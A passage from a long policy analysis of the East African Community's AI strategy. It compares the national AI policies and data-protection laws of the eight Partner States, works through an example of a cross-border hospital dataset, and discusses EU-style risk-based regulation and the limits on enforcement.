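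Tanzania's education and science minister, Adolf Mkenda, agreed that the region should produce knowledge as well as use it, but stressed that it needs more highly skilled people. Tanzania identifies talented students early, trains them intensively and helps them attend leading universities abroad. Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, had made a similar case for sovereignty when the conference opened. According to ITWeb Africa's *EAC moves to create unified "AI Sovereignty" bloc*, she said, "Our data stays in our hands," and added that the economic value of AI in East Africa should go to East Africans.

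There are reasons besides profit to want local control. Audace Niyonkuru, who founded the Rwandan language-technology company Digital Umuganda, pointed out that most AI assistants fit African languages and circumstances poorly because developers train them mainly on non-African data. In *Why East Africa must own its AI future, not import it*, Nyandwi reports experts' warning that foreign systems could lock the region into unsuitable products. Once a health ministry has built its records and staff training around one supplier, switching may be expensive.

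### Would it be better to adopt foreign systems quickly?

The alternative is to use existing tools and worry less about who owns them. One conference panel debated whether to do this for immediate results or to invest heavily in infrastructure, but the report does not record which side prevailed.

The main argument for speed is that people benefit from using AI even if they do not own it. A clinic that diagnoses patients faster with an imported system is better off, even though the licence fee goes abroad. Kenya's minister for EAC affairs, Beatrice Askul, listed uses already under way there, including weather prediction for farmers, cargo scanning and disaster forecasting. Waiting for regional versions of these systems would delay such benefits.

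That cost is hard to estimate. Shaukat Abdulrazak, the top civil servant in Kenya's science department, cited a potential gain for East Africa of US$150–200 billion by 2034, about half to two-thirds of the EAC's official combined GDP. The conference report does not explain the method, define "East Africa" or say whether the figure is annual or cumulative, so the figure doesn't help much in comparing the two approaches.

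Building local systems would also take time. Africa has about 0.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and conference participants expected demand to reach 1.5–2.2 gigawatts by 2030, roughly four to five and a half times as much. Amine Idriss of the African Union's development agency said Africa was still far from controlling enough of its own computing.

Skills are another constraint. KT Press reported that Idris Rai, the acting head of IUCEA, said the region's universities were unprepared for AI, with outdated curricula and too few skilled people. Even Brookings' *AI sovereignty in Kenya*, which favours local ownership, concedes that gender inequality and a lack of skilled professionals make a domestic AI industry very difficult to build. If Kenya would struggle to build one, several other Partner States probably would too.

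Nakul Jain, who runs Wadhwani AI Global, argued that readiness for AI depends mainly on institutions. In his view, governments need capable staff, reliable data and clear accountability before AI can improve their services. He would judge success by those improvements rather than by computing power or the size of investments. This is a problem for a plan centred on infrastructure, because a ministry with poor records will not get much from a sovereign data centre. Jain still wanted countries to adapt AI systems locally, help create them and own them, rather than depend on imports.

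Governments can also gain some control without ownership. Bill Faruki, founder of the AI company MindHyve.ai, proposed three conditions for suppliers. Users must be able to understand why an AI system produced its output, the supplier must not train outside models on local data without a clear benefit to the region, and there must be a full record of how the system reached each decision. Universities and public bodies could write these conditions into their contracts. Faruki has a commercial interest in how institutions buy AI, but the proposal is practical and would work for both foreign and local suppliers.

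A small country might lack the bargaining power to insist on such terms, but eight countries buying on common terms would have more. This is a good argument for regional cooperation even if the EAC never builds its own cloud. Faruki also argued that the region should act soon, before today's contracts become hard to change.

Some companies already combine local development with foreign backing. PAWA AI, which has support from Mozilla and NVIDIA, works in Swahili and other African languages. The company says its tools let governments, schools and businesses run AI systems with less reliance on international cloud providers (*Nairobi hosts East Africa's largest AI policy gathering*, 2026). PAWA AI doesn't meet a strict test of sovereignty because some of its backing comes from abroad, but it may still give users more control than a fully imported service.

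Musenero is right that adoption alone will not bring the profits of AI to East Africa, but the region does not need to own everything it uses. The case for local investment looks strongest for language data and models, where imported products are a poor fit. It is weaker for general-purpose computing and software, where a regional version would be slow to build and might be worse for users. There, it seems more sensible to adopt useful foreign systems now, on contracts that protect local data and allow customers to leave.

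Musenero and Ingabire both spoke of East African control, which leaves open who the owner would be. A shared data centre has to be in a particular country. If it were in Kenya, Burundi's data would be held outside Burundi and could be subject to Kenyan law. Governments that want national sovereignty over their data may not be satisfied with regional control.

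## How far apart are the eight Partner States on AI policy?

Kenya and Rwanda have adopted national AI plans, and Uganda and Tanzania are still drafting theirs. None of the four has passed a law specifically about AI. Kenya came closest, but in late 2026 a Senate committee recommended dropping the country's AI Bill. It is unclear whether Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia or South Sudan has a national AI plan.

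In the Kigali Declaration, ministers agreed to support national AI policies that align with the regional strategy. Uganda and Tanzania can still write regional commitments into their drafts, but Kenya and Rwanda would have to adjust plans they adopted before the regional strategy existed.

### The main comparison covers only four countries

The fullest comparison is CIPIT's July 2026 outlook, which covers Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. It is a desk review of public policies, laws, regulators' publications, academic research and media reports. It examines the direction each government has set for AI, the laws and institutions that apply to it, and the state of the country's data, infrastructure and skills. It gives no scores or rankings because it is meant as a baseline for tracking later changes.

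Their main finding is that all four governments are moving towards explicit AI policies, but that the region is "not converging around a single pathway". In all four countries, most binding rules still come from constitutional rights and data-protection laws. The researchers also found that governments were writing policy and using AI at the same time, so how hospitals and banks use AI may shape national policy as much as policy shapes how they use it.

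CIPIT acknowledges that some countries publish more than others and that some policies exist only as drafts. Another limitation is that documents can show that a government has created an office, but are much less useful for finding out whether the office does anything. The researchers tried to separate formal adoption from signs of implementation, but several of those signs, such as monitoring frameworks and sector guidelines, are documents too.

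CIPIT picked these four countries partly because they had published enough policy to compare. That is reasonable for a comparison, but it probably makes the region look further along on AI policy than it is. CIPIT left out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has roughly a third of the bloc's population.

### Kenya

Kenya launched its Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 on 27 March 2025, according to EY's *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). The Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy is responsible for it. The strategy's three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026) lists nine priority areas, including agriculture, healthcare, security and the creative sector.

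Kenya's strategy is not legally binding, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. One of the strategy's action points is to harmonise digital, tax and cybersecurity laws across East and Central Africa so that companies can handle data lawfully across borders. Kenya therefore had a version of the EAC's goal in its own plan a year before the Kigali Declaration.

Foreign donors helped draft Kenya's strategy. At the launch, the country's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy thanked the European Union, Germany's development ministry and GIZ, and British and Canadian public funders. GIZ has also supported the regional strategy, which may make the two easier to align, though nobody has published a comparison of the texts.

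Funding is a bigger problem. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, put the cost of carrying out the strategy at 152 billion shillings (about US$1.18 billion) and reported that the government had not fully worked out how to pay for it.

Kenya's government released an implementation roadmap for its national AI strategy on 31 December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* lists five strategic priorities and gives the roadmap's status as "under deliberation", so it is unclear how firmly the roadmap commits individual ministries. Kenya aims to have AI in use across public services and the main economic sectors by 2030. Success depends on power generation, skills, data and public trust, according to Nation's *Real test lies ahead for Kenya’s new AI roadmap*.

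Responsibility for coordination has since moved up to the Cabinet. On 30 June 2026, at a meeting chaired by President Ruto, ministers set up a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes the committee's mandate as steering the strategy, coordinating policy across government and making Kenya a regional leader in responsible AI.

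#### The draft policy

Kenya is also writing an AI policy. The strategy sets goals and flagship projects, while the policy would decide who governs AI and which laws need to change. A committee of officials and outside stakeholders prepared the draft, according to the Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy's *Call for Comments* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* lists the public comment period as 21 July to 4 August 2026.

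The draft would create a National AI and Emerging Technologies Council to coordinate policy. Ministries, county governments, universities and companies would do most of the implementation.

The draft framework's treatment of foreign companies is probably its most important part for the EAC. Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at the firm Bowmans in Kenya, explain that the framework would apply to foreign suppliers if people use or rely on their AI systems in Kenya, or if the systems' outputs have "direct and foreseeable effects" there. The draft does not clearly limit this to suppliers that meant to serve the Kenyan market.

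The Bowmans analysis mentions no exemption for suppliers from other Partner States. A company in Kampala whose credit-scoring tool was used by a lender in Nairobi would apparently be treated like a company in California. Kenya could recognise compliance with similar foreign rules, but its Cabinet Secretary, or minister, would decide whether those rules were good enough, using criteria that do not exist yet.

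The draft also makes sovereignty a separate pillar. Kenya would require "critical" systems to run on computers inside the country and would control the export of sensitive or strategic data. Less risky work could stay on commercial clouds. Like Musenero's proposals in Kigali, these measures respond to worries about dependence on foreign platforms and models, but they are meant to protect Kenya rather than East Africa as a whole.

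Like the strategy, the policy would not bind anyone by itself. Issaias and Khaoma expect later legislation to divide liability among the developers, suppliers and users of AI systems.

#### The AI Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill would have created binding duties much sooner. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) dates the bill's publication to 19 February 2026 and its first reading to 2 April.

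The Bill would have set up an independent AI Commissioner with powers to inspect premises, demand information and impose fines. The Commissioner would have classed AI systems as minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems would have had to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment, keep records of their data, and make the systems' decisions explainable.

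The high-risk class covered systems used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration, apparently regardless of what the system did. Under that wording, even the local forecasts that EAC Germany imagined for a tea farmer in Kericho might have counted as high-risk. Later regulations could have narrowed the class.

Anyone who deployed a high-risk system without the required assessment would have faced a fine of up to 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both. The same maximum penalty would have applied to failing to assess a system's effect on jobs. Suppliers would also have had to take measures such as retraining where AI affected employment. These provisions addressed job displacement far more specifically than anything the EAC has disclosed about its own strategy.

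The Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected the Bill in October. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that members thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi had some sympathy with this, because much of Kenya's AI industry consists of start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little money for compliance. But rejecting the Bill leaves Kenya relying on its data-protection law, which covers only some of the problems the Bill addressed.

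CIPIT's outlook describes a debate over whether Kenya should pass an AI law before finishing its national AI policy or seeing the effects of the strategy. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported on 4 December that the committee favoured waiting and had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill. This suggests that the policy was still unfinished.

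The Bill is formally still before the Senate. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on a Kenyan site that tracks parliament, lists it at second reading with no recorded vote. The recommendation makes it unlikely to pass in its present form, but the decision belongs to the full Senate.

#### What has Kenya carried out?

Most of the visible results are institutions and guidance. The Communications Authority runs a regulatory sandbox where companies can test AI products under supervision. The Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice for AI in 2024, and the Media Council has issued guides for journalists. The government has also opened a centre for digital and AI skills with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP).

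The strategy includes performance indicators for each theme, but according to the OECD, the government had not evaluated it as of April 2026. It is therefore too early to say how much the strategy has changed in hospitals, farms or government offices.

### Rwanda

Rwanda adopted its National AI Policy in 2023, earlier than Kenya, although CIPIT's citations sometimes give the year as 2022. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation is responsible for the policy, and the implementation plan runs from 2023 to 2028.

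Rwanda's AI policy makes 14 recommendations in six priority areas. The country wants more computing capacity and AI specialists, better data for training models, and wider use of AI in government and business. It also aims to prepare workers for changing jobs and reduce the risks of AI. The policy sets milestones and names the responsible institutions for each area, which the Kigali Declaration mostly does not do.

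The Responsible AI Office is the most distinctive part of Rwanda's approach, and CIPIT found no equivalent in the other three countries. The office monitors the policy, evaluates the results and leads public communication. It is also responsible for integrating the policy into regional ones, so the EAC should have an obvious partner in Kigali when it starts carrying out the regional strategy.

The office is not a regulator like the one proposed in Kenya's Bill. Rwanda has no AI statute. Its National Cyber Security Authority enforces the data-protection law, which requires permission to store personal data abroad.

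Rwanda has also clarified how public bodies can share data with one another, an issue that often holds up government AI projects. Public bodies were unsure whether the data-protection law allowed such sharing. In May 2025 the Cabinet approved a National Data Sharing Policy that lets them share data through legally binding agreements. A health agency and a statistics office, for example, could then combine records without negotiating the basic rules each time.

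The government is also working with the Gates Foundation on a Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, announced in April 2025, with projects in health, agriculture and education. In one passage CIPIT describes the hub as still being set up, but in another it refers to a "portfolio of deployed use cases". It does not report how many people use the resulting services.

Rwanda has had a framework for measuring its AI readiness since October 2022 and designed it for repeated use, but CIPIT could not find published results comparing one round with the next. Three years into the policy, Rwanda has the clearest institutional arrangements of the four countries, but little public evidence of what they have achieved.

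### Uganda

Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance is drafting an AI and Emerging Technologies Strategy, which will also cover blockchain, robotics and internet-connected devices. An 11-member task force from government, universities and technical institutions is guiding the work.

The timetable has slipped. On 1 April 2026, the *Daily Monitor* reported that the ministry expected the strategy to be ready by June. Six months later, *Govt to launch National AI Strategy this year* (Nalubwama, 2026) gave the new target as the end of 2026. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

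Uganda's National Information Technology Authority is encouraging each sector to write its own AI rules instead of waiting for a national policy. Julian Rweju, a director at the authority, told an audience in Kampala that a policy could be obsolete by the time the government enacted it. The Bank of Uganda has already issued some rules for finance. Working sector by sector is quicker, but the national strategy may eventually have to fit around rules that regulators wrote separately.

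The government is meanwhile expanding its own use of AI. Rweju said officials wanted to use national identity numbers to track what people look for on government websites and tailor services to them. Someone who often searched for farming information would see more of it. That might be convenient, but the state would be building profiles of its citizens before it has an AI policy. Christopher Kantinti of the national registration authority argued at the same event that people should be able to correct AI decisions that affect them.

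In October 2026, Uganda's ICT ministry launched a National Data Strategy for 2026/27–2030/31, with technical help from UNDP and UN Global Pulse, the United Nations' data-innovation unit. Its pillars are data governance, data infrastructure and the use of data (allAfrica, *Why ICT Ministry Launched Uganda's National Data Strategy 2026-2031*, 2026). Officials see the strategy as preparation for the national AI plan (Whitehead, *Uganda Launches Five-Year Data Strategy as Groundwork for National AI Plan*, 2026).

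Uganda has also assessed its readiness for AI using a method from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The method examines a country's institutions, data systems, governance and wider society before the country adopts AI on a large scale. The process began with a workshop in February 2026. CIPIT says the consultation to validate the findings took place in May, while Katusiime (2026), in *AI@70*, says it was in June. Both dates fall before the strategy was finished, so the drafters could use the findings.

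In an earlier survey by the ministry and the International Telecommunication Union, a large majority of the Ugandan institutions surveyed knew of no national AI policy. The survey identified the lack of one as an obstacle to consistent and responsible AI use.

### Tanzania

Tanzania had a draft national AI strategy under discussion when CIPIT published its outlook. The ministry responsible for ICT is leading the work. There is no confirmation that the government has since adopted the strategy.

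The slower pace is partly a choice. Tanzania decided to begin with guidelines because AI use was still at an early stage, and to consult widely before moving to firmer policy. It has a February 2022 policy framework for AI in health and January 2025 guidelines for AI in education. The education guidelines require each school, college or university to write its own rules on matters such as privacy, ethics and student wellbeing, and to review them periodically.

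That leaves individual institutions to decide a lot for themselves. A large university can probably write sensible rules, but a small rural school may struggle to. The task is harder because the education guidelines were no longer on the ministry's website by the time CIPIT published its report.

Tanzania completed its UNESCO readiness assessment in 2025, before Uganda did. Tanzania scored better on infrastructure and data than on technical skills and institutional capacity. CIPIT concludes that the country has plenty of uses for AI but lacks the specialists and coordination to expand them. Tanzania had no national AI strategy in August 2025, but by then one tool that detects crop diseases had reportedly reached about 63,000 farmers.

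Tanzania's idea of AI sovereignty includes "values sovereignty" as well as control over technology and data. CIPIT traces this to the national development plan for 2050 and the country's long-standing principle of self-reliance. Kenya's draft policy focuses more on where systems run and who controls them. Both governments could support "AI sovereignty" in a regional document and still disagree about what it requires.

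### Burundi, the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan

Much less is clear about the other four. Most coverage of the EAC strategy is in English and contains little about their national policies. A ministry could have a draft in French or Somali that outsiders have not noticed, so the lack of information does not prove that these governments have done nothing.

**Burundi's** position is the hardest of the four to determine. None of its ministers was listed as a speaker at the session that endorsed the Kigali Declaration, and the conference report does not attribute any specific request to the country. It is unconfirmed whether Burundi has an AI strategy or an office in charge of one.

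The **Democratic Republic of the Congo** has a broad digital law, the Digital Code of 2023, which could support later rules on AI. It is unclear whether the government has a finished AI strategy, or whether it sent the written comments on the regional draft that the Digital Leaders Forum requested. The country's population is so large that a regional plan written without much Congolese input would have a serious gap.

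**Somalia** has had a data-protection law since 2023, but its AI policy is unconfirmed. The more immediate difficulty may be that it has not yet brought the EAC's treaties into national law, and common AI rules would have little effect there until it does.

**South Sudan** has the same legal work to do. In Kigali, its information minister promised to work with the ministries for higher education and EAC affairs. This suggests political interest but doesn't settle which of the three ministries would lead. As with the others, no adopted national AI strategy is confirmed.

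### The eight countries compared

In this table, "unconfirmed" means that the position is unclear, and not that the country has no policy.

| Partner State | Main AI document and status, early December 2026 | Lead body | AI law or bill | Carried out so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | AI Strategy 2025–2030, launched March 2025; separate AI policy apparently still in draft | ICT ministry, with a Cabinet committee since June 2026 | No law; Senate committee recommends dropping the 2026 Bill | Roadmap, sandbox, media guidance, skills centre |
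| Rwanda | National AI Policy, 2023, with a plan to 2028 | ICT ministry and Responsible AI Office | No AI law | Dedicated office, data-sharing policy, readiness framework; AI Scaling Hub under way |
| Uganda | AI and Emerging Technologies Strategy, due by the end of 2026 | ICT ministry and AI task force | No AI law; central bank rules for finance | UNESCO assessment, National Data Strategy |
| Tanzania | National AI strategy in draft when last reported, July 2026 | ICT ministry | No AI law | UNESCO assessment, health framework, education guidelines |
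| Burundi | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| DR Congo | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; has a general Digital Code | Unconfirmed |
| Somalia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| South Sudan | Unconfirmed | Unclear; information minister spoke for it in Kigali | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Which differences does a regional strategy have to resolve?

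A difference matters to the EAC mainly when it stops people, data or services from crossing a border, or stops governments from sharing what they have agreed to share. Many of the differences in the table have neither effect.

Kenya's plan to regulate foreign suppliers is the clearest case for a regional agreement. If each country wrote similar rules, a small company might need separate approval in all eight. The governments could avoid this by agreeing when an assessment in one Partner State counts in the others. Their laws could still differ, but they would need to trust one another's regulators, which will be hard where no regulator is responsible for AI.

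The Partner States would also need roughly the same definition of a high-risk system. Otherwise Rwanda might treat a farming tool as harmless while Kenya required a human rights assessment for it. The delay to Kenya's Bill helps, because ministers can agree on definitions more easily before national parliaments have fixed their own. But they may use the time badly, and Uganda's regulators are already writing rules sector by sector.

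Requirements to keep data at home, such as Kenya's proposed local hosting for critical systems and Rwanda's permission rule, could also prevent governments from using a shared data centre. The regional strategy would have to establish which data could be stored there and whose law would govern it.

Measurement is a smaller problem, but the Partner States themselves asked for baseline data. Kenya has its own indicators, Rwanda has its readiness framework, and Tanzania and Uganda have used UNESCO's assessment. The EAC could choose a few figures that all eight governments can collect, such as the number of public AI services in operation. It could also use the UNESCO assessment everywhere, though that measures readiness and would not show whether services had improved.

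Each country also needs to name an office, new or existing, that can speak for its government. Rwanda already has one, Kenya could use its ICT ministry, and South Sudan could choose among the three ministries its minister mentioned. Otherwise, EASTECO may collect eight sets of comments without knowing which ones represent a government's position.

The EAC can leave most of the other differences as they are. It matters little whether a country calls its document a strategy or a policy, or whether it starts with national legislation or guidelines for schools. National plans can end in different years, Tanzania can prioritize agriculture while Kenya promotes its creative industries, and fines can differ between countries.

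Cooperation can also start before every country has a finished AI strategy. Under variable geometry, Kenya and Rwanda could begin recognising each other's assessments while Burundi and Somalia joined shared training programmes. The four less-documented countries should still help write the common definitions, because otherwise they would have to accept rules that neighbouring countries had designed around their own laws.

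## What rules would govern data and AI across borders?

The EAC has no binding law on personal data or AI, only an older framework of recommendations on cyberlaw. In the Kigali Declaration, ministers promised harmonised data governance and risk-based AI regulation. Until they agree on the details, each country's own law determines what can cross its borders.

Most of these laws concern personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and do not mention AI. They still matter a great deal to AI developers, who often need medical, financial or school records to train their systems.

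### Which countries restrict the export of personal data?

At least six of the eight Partner States have a law covering personal data. A country marked "unconfirmed" may still have a rule.

| Partner State | Law | Regulator | When can personal data leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data Protection Act, 2019 | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | With safeguards, necessity or consent; sensitive data needs consent and safeguards |
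| Uganda | Data Protection and Privacy Act, 2019 | Personal Data Protection Office | With consent, or if the destination offers equivalent protection |
| Rwanda | Law No 058/2021 | National Cyber Security Authority | Storage abroad needs the Authority's permission |
| Tanzania | Personal Data Protection Act, 2022 | Personal Data Protection Commission | Unconfirmed |
| Somalia | Data Protection Act, 2023 | Data Protection Authority | Unconfirmed |
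| DR Congo | Digital Code, 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Burundi | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| South Sudan | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

**Kenya**'s *Data Protection Act* allows an organisation to process sensitive data, including health records, abroad only if the person the data is about consents and the organisation obtains confirmation that suitable safeguards exist (section 49). The Data Commissioner can prohibit or suspend a transfer, or attach conditions to it.

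Organisations have more options for transferring ordinary personal data. They can show the Commissioner that they have safeguards, or that the transfer is necessary for a purpose such as carrying out a contract with the person concerned.

Under Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations*, a country counts as having safeguards if it has ratified the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, or has a reciprocal data-protection agreement with Kenya. Related companies can also adopt binding corporate rules, which are common standards that the people whose data they hold can enforce. The Commissioner can separately declare a country's protection adequate.

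Kenya also requires organisations that handle personal data for elections, basic education, civil registration or primary and secondary health care to either process it in Kenya or keep "at least one serving copy" there. A hospital that keeps a working copy in Nairobi can still send another abroad if it meets the other conditions.

It is less clear whether an organisation needs the Commissioner's approval in advance. The regulations let it assess the safeguards itself and keep a record of the transfer to show the Commissioner on request. But the law firm CMS describes a High Court case about employees' data sent to Scotland, in which the petitioner feared the data included medical information. The court held that the organisations involved had to inform the Commissioner, show that the transfer met the legal conditions and obtain approval, so a cautious hospital would seek approval before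 a transfer.

**Uganda** has looser rules. Personal data can leave the country if the person consents or if the destination protects it at least as well as Ugandan law does. The regulator has confirmed that organisations do not need approval for each transfer, according to DLA Piper's *Uganda data protection regulator clarifies compliance requirements for offshore entities* (2025). They give an undertaking about foreign processing when they register.

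It is hard to know which countries qualify. The regulator is supposed to publish a list but had not done so when DLA Piper wrote its guide to the Ugandan rules. Without a list, each organisation has to judge foreign laws for itself. Once the data is abroad, sending it on to a third country requires the consent of the person it concerns.

Uganda also applies its law to organisations outside the country that handle Ugandan citizens' data, as The Global Legal Post explains. The regulator has used this power against Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp, which argued in effect that it had no authority over them because they had no company or office in Uganda. The regulator disagreed and ordered them to register and comply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uganda data regulator orders Meta WhatsApp LLC to comply*.

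Rwanda's cybersecurity authority decides whether data can be sent abroad. The country's data protection law, like Uganda's, covers some foreign organisations. Tanzania's law took effect in May 2023 and created a regulator, but its exact conditions for sending data abroad are unconfirmed.

### An example: patient records from three countries

Suppose a hospital group with branches in Nairobi, Kampala and Dar es Salaam wants to train a model that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It plans to pool patient records from all three branches on a server in Kampala. Today it would have to do roughly the following.

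1. Decide whether it needs identifiable records. Removing names is not enough if somebody could still match a scan, a date and a hospital to a patient. If nobody could, most data-protection duties would fall away. The group may want to link scans to later laboratory results, however, so assume that the records remain identifiable.

2. Check who will handle the Kenyan records. Health data must be under the responsibility of a health-care provider or a person with a legal duty of secrecy. The group cannot simply hand the files to an outside AI company.

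3. Obtain consent from each Kenyan patient and confirm that the data will be safe in Uganda. The group could adopt binding corporate rules for its three hospitals. Because of the High Court ruling, it should also ask the Data Commissioner for approval.

4. Keep a working copy of the Kenyan records in Kenya, since they come from health care.

5. Register with Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office. The Ugandan records stay in the country, so the export rule does not apply. But according to the text of the Act on ULII, any further use of data must be compatible with the purpose for which the organisation collected it. The group would need to show that training a model is compatible with treating patients, or ask them again.

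6. Ask Tanzania's Personal Data Protection Commission what permission it needs to send records to Kampala, and meet those conditions.

7. Check the rules on automated decisions before using the model. In Kenya, these cover decisions made "without any human involvement". If a doctor reviews every result, they probably do not apply. None of the three countries has an AI law that would require testing, although medical-device rules might.

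Getting consent in Kenya is the hardest part, because the group may have thousands of old X-rays from patients who have moved, changed their phone numbers or died. The patients it can still reach may be wealthier or more urban than the rest, so a model trained only on their X-rays could be less accurate for everyone else.

Kenya's research exemption might offer a way around this. It covers data processed only for research, provided that the processing meets "the relevant conditions" and the results do not identify anyone. A university study could make a reasonable case for the exemption, but a hospital group that planned to sell the finished model would have a weaker one, because research would no longer be the only purpose.

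The group could also move the server to Nairobi. The Kenyan records would then stay in Kenya, and the Ugandan records could be sent there if Kenya's protection was equivalent to Uganda's. This is probably the easier arrangement today, even if Kampala has better computers or cheaper electricity. Strict data export rules give organisations a reason to put shared facilities in the strictest country.

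A third option is federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model, so no patient files cross a border. But each hospital needs computing power and technical staff, and the shared changes can sometimes reveal information about patients.

### What would common rules change?

Harmonised rules would give the three countries the same definitions and conditions, so the group could use one consent form and one test of whether records are anonymous. Governments could also agree on when hospitals may reuse old records without contacting every patient, for example if an ethics committee approves the project and the records stay in a secure facility.

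Under mutual recognition, the countries' laws could remain different, but each regulator would accept the others' approvals. The group would apply to one regulator, probably Uganda's if the server was in Kampala, and that regulator's decision would count in Kenya and Tanzania.

Kenya could do part of this without waiting for an EAC law. Its regulations already treat a country as safe if it has a reciprocal agreement with Kenya, so the government could sign agreements with the other seven Partner States, one at a time or together. The Data Commissioner could also declare those states' data protection adequate.

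Neither step would remove the consent requirement for health data, because that requirement is in the Act itself. Kenya's parliament would have to amend the Act, or the EAC would have to pass a law that took precedence over it, so adopting the regional AI strategy would not be enough.

Mutual recognition also depends on regulators trusting one another, and there are reasons to doubt Uganda's. Data Protection Africa, which compares privacy laws across the continent, rates the Ugandan regulator as neither independent of other public bodies nor adequately protected against undue removal of its leaders. The rating may be out of date, but the regulator is part of the National Information Technology Authority, and an official from that authority has described plans to use national identity numbers to track what people look for on government websites. Kenyan patients might reasonably ask how well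 a regulator within the same organisation would protect their records.

Governments would also have to decide who handles a complaint. If a data breach in Kampala exposed records from Nairobi, a Kenyan patient should be able to complain in Kenya and get an answer. Kenya's Act requires the Commissioner to finish investigating a complaint within 90 days, which would be hard without Uganda's help.

Sibomana and colleagues report that the ethics panel at the Kigali conference favoured classifying data and controlling its use over "rigid localisation". Public crop statistics could then move freely across borders, while medical records faced tighter rules. One panellist came from Microsoft, which sells cloud services and would benefit from fewer limits on where data goes. The panel's argument is still good, because strict localisation could leave eight countries building separate data centres for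 information that poses little risk.

### What is risk-based regulation?

Resolution 11 of the Kigali Declaration calls for risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI. The ethics panel had recommended a similar approach, with compulsory audits in areas such as healthcare, education and justice.

The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. People usually describe it as having four tiers.

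| Tier | Examples | Main duty | Original start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; manipulation that causes serious harm | Banned | February 2025 |
| High risk | Screening job applicants; assessing people's credit; many medical devices | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow human oversight | August 2026 for listed uses; August 2027 for regulated products |
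| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; most video games | No special duties | None |

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large systems on which companies build chatbots and other products. Since August 2025, developers have had to document new models, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks.

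The table's dates for high-risk systems may have changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on these systems until no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators were still negotiating the change in spring 2026, so East African officials who want to follow the EU timetable will need to check the final dates.

The hospital group's tuberculosis model would probably be high-risk under the EU system, because software that helps diagnose disease usually counts as a medical device. The developer would have to show that the training data was suitable, explain the model's limits to doctors and monitor its performance after release.

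The EU Act is narrower than Kenya's stalled AI Bill, which treated entire sectors as high-risk. The Act mostly lists particular uses within a sector. For example, a system that marks exams would be high-risk, but one that plans a school's bus routes would not. A regional definition should follow the EU, because each high-risk system will get less attention as the list grows.

### What could a small regulator enforce?

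The EU has 27 member states, established product-safety agencies and much more money than the EAC, but the Commission still wanted more time. CIPIT lists limited technical capacity among regulators and inadequate enforcement as problems in East Africa. Copying the whole EU Act would probably create duties that nobody enforced.

Some duties are much easier to enforce than others. Uganda's regulator could establish whether Meta had registered without examining any code. It would need far more expertise to decide whether one of Meta's models discriminated against speakers of a particular language. A small office should therefore start with what it can verify from documents, such as whether a supplier has registered a high-risk system, named a responsible person and tested the system on local data.

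Regulators could also rely on complaints and investigate a few important cases each year. Public purchasing would help, because a health ministry doesn't need to go to court to refuse to buy a system that lacks test results.

Accepting foreign assessments would save work too. If a European body had already examined a diagnostic system, Kenya could accept the body's findings on security and record-keeping. It should still ask for local evidence of accuracy, since Kenyan hospitals may use different scanners and treat different diseases.

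Fines are a weak tool against large companies. Kenya's Data Commissioner can fine a company up to 5 million shillings (about US$39,000) or 1 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, so even a multinational cannot face more than 5 million shillings in a single penalty notice. The EU's highest fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is *higher*.

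Kenya can suspend data transfers, which would probably worry a company that depends on sending Kenyan data to servers abroad more than a US$39,000 fine would. The Act also entitles people to compensation for damage, including distress, though they would have to pursue it.

### Who could test an AI system?

Audits require people who can test a system independently of its developer, and East Africa has few places for them to work. In Kigali, a panel discussing a dataset for Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, complained of limited infrastructure for testing models and a lack of dedicated laboratories. Without such facilities, it is hard to know how accurate a language model is or whether it handles different dialects.

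Kenya and Uganda already have some foundations for testing AI. Kenya's Communications Authority runs a regulatory sandbox, and Ugandan law allows the Bank of Uganda to supervise trials of new payment technology. But a product can go through a sandbox without passing a demanding test, and CIPIT notes that the Ugandan law has no detailed guidelines for checking that AI is safe for the public before widespread use.

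Researchers at Makerere University's AI health lab in Kampala are developing tools that screen for malaria, tuberculosis and cervical cancer using microscopes attached to smartphones. University researchers with this expertise could also help to evaluate such tools, provided that they do not assess their own work.

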